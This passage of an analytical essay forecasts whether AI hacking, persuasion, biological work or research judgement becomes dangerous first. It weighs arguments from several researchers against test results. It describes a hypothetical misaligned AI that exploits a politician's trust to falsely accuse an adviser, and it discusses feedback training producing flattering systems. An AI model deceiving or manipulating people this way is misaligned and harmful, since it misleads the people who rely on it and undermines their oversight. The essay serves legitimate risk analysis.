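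In his view, AI research suits RL even better than mathematics does in that partial success is visible. A researcher trying to double training speed can see when they are halfway there, whereas someone working on a proof may not be able to tell when they are close. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another. Practising on these tasks still takes a lot of computation. If each attempt used eight chips for an hour, a million attempts would take 8 million chip hours, nearly three times what DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model for R1.

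Patel's first objection is about ideas that take a long time to pay off, such as scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and compute. Scaling laws made later models better, but finding them took careful thought and many experiments, and a reward for speeding up a small model wouldn't obviously have led to them. Greenblatt replies that the important ideas in AI are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that scaling laws take only minutes to explain. He thinks AI mostly lacks a feel for which experiments to run and how to set them up.

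This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues also lacked the feel for experiments that Greenblatt describes. Greenblatt accepts that today's models only match mediocre researchers, and that such researchers aren't much help.

They agree more about the largest experiments. Greenblatt thinks decisions about these experiments are the hardest part of AI research to check, because a company gets only a few tries. Developers can work around this by training smaller models more often, or by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, as Anthropic found when it tried to transfer its agents' supervision method.

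They also disagree about whether AI would still need human experts. Patel attributes much of AI's recent progress in programming to an industry that pays experts for demonstrations and practice tasks. Greenblatt estimates that leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and believes that better-designed tasks, many of them now built by AI, matter more than additional experts. Patel answers that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is a small share of it. He is right that something can be essential despite a small share of spending, but this doesn't show that expert data is essential.

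Patel's main doubt is about skills outside research, such as negotiating a trade deal or running a business. No simulation reproduces these well, so an automated researcher couldn't easily tell whether its new model had become good at them. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* develops this view, arguing that most skills require practice and that companies lack the data for that practice, often because nobody has recorded it.

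Greenblatt expects broad training to teach models to learn new jobs quickly. As evidence, he says that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even on tasks that are difficult to check, and that exceptions are hard to find. Pretraining also improved over that period, so the gains may not have come from RL on checkable tasks. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained only on small research tasks then did better on questions like those in the NeurIPS test.

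Patel has since moved closer to Greenblatt on research. Noahpinion quotes him arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models now excel at, where persistence and wide knowledge uncover many results that people had missed. That leaves open whether the skills would transfer to business or politics. Greenblatt argues that AI could transform the world without that transfer, if it became good enough at designing chips, robots and factories.

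## Forecasts of which dangerous capability comes first

AI overtook a skilled researcher at speeding up code, which a program can score, before it could write a research paper that experts would accept. Several forecasters use such differences in the feedback available for each task to predict which dangerous capabilities will arrive first. They disagree most about persuasion, which some expect to come early and others expect to come last.

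### Short conversations and cheap feedback

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argued that persuasion suits AI training because conversations are short and feedback is easy to collect. A company can show different adverts to different users and compare the results, or pay people to chat with a model and report their opinions. Barnes calculated that at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats. That is nearly six times the number of attempts DeepSeek's R1-Zero made during RL training. A model can also start by imitating skilled persuaders, and Barnes guessed that standard tactics, rhetoric and a show of sympathy are quite effective on most listeners.

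She compared persuasion with long-term planning. A model could learn to persuade from conversations lasting minutes or hours, even if its reward depended on the listener's opinion several days later. Learning to carry out plans over months is a much harder RL problem. Persuasive AI might therefore influence society for several years before AI could do most of a chief executive's job.

Barnes considered this possible but not likely. Under her strictest definition, a person who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, and then has an even chance of trusting it more than any other source for the next few days. She gave a 15% probability that this would be technically possible at least a year before long-term planning. She gave 30% each to two weaker forms: a companion as influential as a charismatic partner, and an assistant that people rely on for answers they can't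 check. She called all three numbers "very made-up".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more confident, writing on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no reason in the post, which is reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. If superhuman general intelligence means doing everything better than people, no single skill can arrive after it, so the forecast leaves open whether persuasion comes before hacking or mathematics.

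### Tasks that a program can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a reason to expect hacking and mathematics first. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law and lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
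3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The score is graded, so it can rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. He also expects its abilities to be "jagged", meaning that it will be much better at tasks that are easy to verify.

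Hacking meets the first four conditions, and it can meet the fifth if researchers score each step of an attack separately. Persuasion arguably meets three, because a researcher can define success as a change in the listener's rating, a company can hold many conversations at once, and a rating from 0 to 100 is a graded score. But each conversation takes minutes, and ratings change for many reasons unrelated to the persuader.

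Suppose ratings vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 points, and a developer wants to detect a difference $\delta$ of 1 point between two ways of persuading. By the usual statistical standards, the number of conversations needed for each is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

Barnes's 30 million chats would therefore be enough to settle about 2,400 such comparisons. RL can learn from many noisy scores without settling each comparison, so this figure isn't a limit on what RL could achieve. By contrast, a single run usually shows whether an attack on a computer works.

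Laboratory experiments in biology are too slow to meet the speed condition and usually fail the scale condition as well. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test. In AI research, making code faster meets all five conditions, but judging whether a paper is worth publishing does not, because experts can disagree.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. He notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have much less data on tasks that are hard to check, which makes the benchmark record weak evidence that AI lags on them.

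In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar argument with three conditions: a model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times, and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. His examples of what can be checked include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A website can record viewing time, clicks and purchases for millions of people without asking them anything. So some commercial forms of influence can be scored automatically, even if changing someone's political opinion is hard to score.

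### Human examples and checks together

Wei's law concerns how easy a task is to check and leaves out human examples. Alignment researchers who credit imitation with most of language models' abilities propose instead that imitation makes models good at tasks with plenty of human examples, RL makes them good at tasks where a program can check the result, and models do best at tasks with both. Their standard example is software debugging, because people have written a great deal about it and a test shows whether a fix worked.

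Hacking, programming and mathematics have both plenty of examples and an easy, reliable way to check results. Text-based persuasion has plenty of examples but no such check, and laboratory bench work often has neither. By this rule, hacking should come first, then persuasion, then bench work.

The two views differ most on tasks that are easy to check but unlike anything people have done. Wei's law implies that AI will master these tasks if they can be solved at all. The alignment researchers consider this unproven for language models. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a partial test, because a program scores them and they are meant to be unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra's high scores support Wei's view, but people design the games and solve all of them, so the games aren't far from human thought.

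### Hacking as a by-product of coding

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) give dates for a similar sequence of capabilities. In their scenario, a fictional American AI company trains a model to write code and browse the web, and the same training makes it a good hacker. By February 2027, the company's best model is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, and thousands of copies can work at once. A superhuman coder follows in March, and by August an AI is better than any person at every part of AI research.

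Research judgement comes later than coding in the scenario because feedback is slower and there is less data to learn from. In January 2027, the company's model is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but it only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff at deciding what to study.

The AI 2027 scenario gives no date for superhuman persuasion. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team debated whether to include it and ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible. He also expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI-assisted bioterrorism does, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Only the first reason concerns AI's abilities, so hacking could cause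 alarm first even if AI became equally good at biology at the same time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they thought progress could be up to about five times faster or slower. The AI Futures Project has since compared the scenario with events and says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Judging the scenario on the order of events is safer than judging it on the exact dates.

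### Why persuasion might come last

Barnes also gave an argument against AI becoming highly persuasive early. People who could manipulate others and resist manipulation probably had an advantage throughout human evolution, so few easy tricks should still work on us. She noted that political canvassing seems to have small effects, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Humans did not evolve under comparable pressure to be good at number theory or breaking into computers. Some forecasters therefore expect AI to surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it surpasses them at persuasion.

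Alexander replies that the most charismatic people are unlikely to be at the limit of what is possible. If people had reached a natural limit, many would be bunched just below it, but very few are as charismatic as Bill Clinton, just as very few can run as fast as Usain Bolt. This is a good reason to think better persuaders are possible, but it doesn't show how hard they would be to train.

Another argument is that models have had little practice at influencing people. They learn about people by reading and from reward models trained on people's judgements, which teaches them to predict what people will say but not how to change it. To give models this practice, developers would have to hire a great many people or find a good substitute. On this view, even advanced AI might have poor social skills.

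The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests another way persuasion could come late. In its hypothetical example, an AI has given a politician excellent advice for months. When the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician's staff use the same AI, so their reports seem to confirm the claim. The politician barely checks the accusation because the AI has earned so much trust, an advantage it would not have in an argument with a stranger.

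The essay is set at a time when AI outperforms people at every task they can do remotely. If strong persuasion depends on that level of usefulness, it will come after superhuman hacking and AI research. But people may come to trust a less capable assistant that handles their daily questions well, as in Barnes's weaker definition. The essay notes that in January 2026 the American defence secretary announced that the Grok and Google models would operate on the Pentagon's network. Officials may therefore rely on AI long before it can do all their work.

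### The forecasts against the record

Few of these forecasters rank all four capabilities, so some of the rankings below are inferred from their arguments. The dates come from tests, so AI may have surpassed a group earlier.

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Biological work | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | Many | Many | Many for knowledge, few for bench skill | Many for code, few for choosing experiments |
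| Cost and delay of a check | Little cost, seconds | About $3 and ten minutes per chat; months for lasting effects | Seconds for a written answer; days or weeks for an experiment | Minutes for code; days of expert time for a paper |
| Length of task | Minutes to days | Minutes to months | Minutes to weeks | Hours to months |
| Place if short tasks with cheap feedback come first | Early | Early | Late at the bench | Late for whole projects |
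| Place if easy checks decide | First | Late | Last at the bench | Early for code, late for judgement |
| Place if evolution decides | Before persuasion | Last | Before persuasion | Before persuasion |
| Place if examples and checks both matter | First | Middle | Last at the bench | Early for code, late for judgement |
| Place if persuasion needs trust in a highly capable AI | Before persuasion | After most remote work | Unclear at the bench | Before persuasion |
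| Date in the 2027 scenario | February 2027, just below the best | None | None against a human group | August 2027, above the best |
| AI passed laypeople | By April 2026, inferred | By 2025 | Not shown | By April 2026 for code, inferred |
| AI passed professionals | Perhaps April 2026, from estimated working times | November 2025 to April 2026, typed chat | Not shown | May 2025 to April 2026 for code; not for papers |
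| AI passed the best people tested | No direct comparison | November 2025 to April 2026, typed chat | Not shown | Not shown |

The clearest evidence of AI outperforming people is in persuasion, which comes last in two of these arguments. This is partly because researchers have compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers on the same task. Nobody has published a similar comparison with the best hackers, so AI could have surpassed them without anyone measuring it. The table is therefore stronger evidence that persuasion came early than that it came before hacking.

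Altman's forecast has held up so far. AI out-persuaded champions in typed conversation while its research papers were far below publication standard. But persuasion wasn't special in this respect, since AI also did very well at mathematics and hacking before it became superhuman in general.

Barnes was right that short conversations would favour persuasion, but models seem to have become persuasive without the RL on real conversations that she had in mind. Her strictest standard, that people come to trust AI above other sources, is still untested because the trials measured only agreement with a statement.

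Wei's law fits AI's progress in mathematics, hacking and making code run faster. It doesn't rule out success at tasks that are hard to check, but AI's success at persuasion weakens the case for his expectation that AI will be much stronger at tasks that are easy to check. Karpathy allows for such cases because he recognises that imitation and skills learned on other tasks can also produce abilities, though he considers imitation a weaker method.

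The evolutionary argument fits AI's tie with the coached debaters at human speed and length, but it fails for AI without those limits. Evolution may have left little room to improve on what a person can say in 50 words, but no human ancestor ever met someone who could write 300 words of relevant evidence in less than a second.

The order in which capabilities arrive in *AI 2027* has also held up so far. Anthropic has described its models' hacking skill as a by-product of better coding, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking five months before the date when the scenario's model comes close to the best hackers. The agents in the NeurIPS test showed the gap between engineering and research judgement that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. It is too early to judge their dates for superhuman coding and research.

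Some evidence supports Alexander's forecast too. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest models had not reached its threshold for novel biological weapons, and in July, AI agents broke into a real company's systems. But comparing an incident with a company's rating of its own models can't show which threat had advanced further.

### How the comparison group changes the order

In the 2026 trials, the gap between random laypeople and coached elite debaters was only 5 points, less than AI's 8.2-point lead over the laypeople. In 2025, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. If AI improves at roughly that rate, it can go from matching laypeople to beating elite debaters in about a year.

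Human skill varies much more in hacking. Most people wouldn't know how to begin the attack on AISI's simulated company network, so a model could beat laypeople at hacking years before it matched the best professionals. Hacking probably came before persuasion if models are compared with laypeople, but persuasion has the earlier confirmed date if they are compared with the best people tested.

Evolution could explain why people differ so little in their ability to persuade. If everyone's ancestors needed to persuade others, most people should be reasonably good at it. That could make it hard for AI to match an average person, but easier to overtake the best person soon afterwards.

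The order also depends on the length of the task. AI has beaten expert persuaders in short conversations, but most of the effect faded within months, and nobody has compared AI with people over a long relationship. In hacking, AI has sometimes completed work that would take a professional days, though only on undefended networks. The evidence for long tasks is therefore stronger in hacking, as we would expect from Wei's law. A program can check whether each step of an attack worked, but it is much harder to tell whether one conversation has brought someone closer to changing their mind six months later.

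A capability can also become dangerous before it is superhuman. The hacking model in *AI 2027* is slightly worse than the best people, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Similarly, Barnes argues that a shortage of human time limits persuasion today. Friends and partners probably influence opinions more than adverts do, but no campaign has enough people to befriend every voter. An AI only as persuasive as an ordinary person could still have a large effect if millions of people talked to it every day.

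### What would change the order

Persuasion would probably advance fastest if a developer applied RL to the reactions of its own users. Suppose a company's chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, and one in 1,000 ends with the user saying it has changed their mind. In 53 days, the company would collect 5.3 million such examples, as many as the attempts R1-Zero made. These users might have been unusually open to persuasion, so the company would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the model and compare the results. It would also need to follow up with users, because what they say just after a conversation may not match what they later believe or do.

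This could happen without anyone setting out to build a persuasive AI. Barnes warned that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Such a system would change few minds at first, but people might come to trust it, which would let it influence them later. In October 2025, Altman said accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

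Realistic simulated people would remove a further obstacle. Karpathy's first condition is that a model can start again, but a person who has heard one argument can't go back to not having heard it. A simulated person can. How much this helps depends on how well the simulation predicts real reactions. If a developer tests $n$ strategies on simulated people and uses the best one on real people, the expected gain over an average strategy is roughly

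$$\text{gain} = r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the simulated and real effects, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real effects across strategies, and $m_n$ depends on the number of strategies tested and is about 1.87 for 20 strategies. With 20 strategies and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, a perfect simulation would add 3.7 points, and one with a correlation of 0.3 would add 1.1. RL searches much harder than this, so it would be more likely to find strategies that work only on the simulation. The large differences between listener models in earlier experiments suggest that good simulations are still some time away.

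Better checks could also make other capabilities arrive sooner. Wei points out that developers can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing tests for a program. Automated laboratories might make some biological experiments easier to verify. In *AI 2027*, once AI can do all the coding, the company uses it to build training tasks for research judgement, and AI goes from superhuman coding to superhuman research in five months.

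Skills might also transfer without new checks. A commenter on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* expects developers to teach models to reason on tasks with quick feedback and then apply that reasoning to tasks with slower feedback. If this worked well, dangerous capabilities would arrive closer together, and governments would have less time to learn from the first before facing the next.

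A developer can also choose not to train a skill. Barnes suggests not fine-tuning models on simple customer feedback and not building systems that are too good at persuasion. This could prevent further gains from RL aimed at persuasion, but it wouldn't remove what models have learned from human text. Leaving hacking out of the training tasks may achieve even less, because models can learn much of it from ordinary programming. Dangerous biology skills might be easier to limit, since the technical details make up a much smaller share of human text than arguments or code do, and a developer could leave some of them out of the training data.

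One company's restraint also doesn't stop others. Even if a developer never trained its open model to persuade, anyone with data like that from the 2025 persuasion experiments could train a reward model to choose the model's most persuasive replies.
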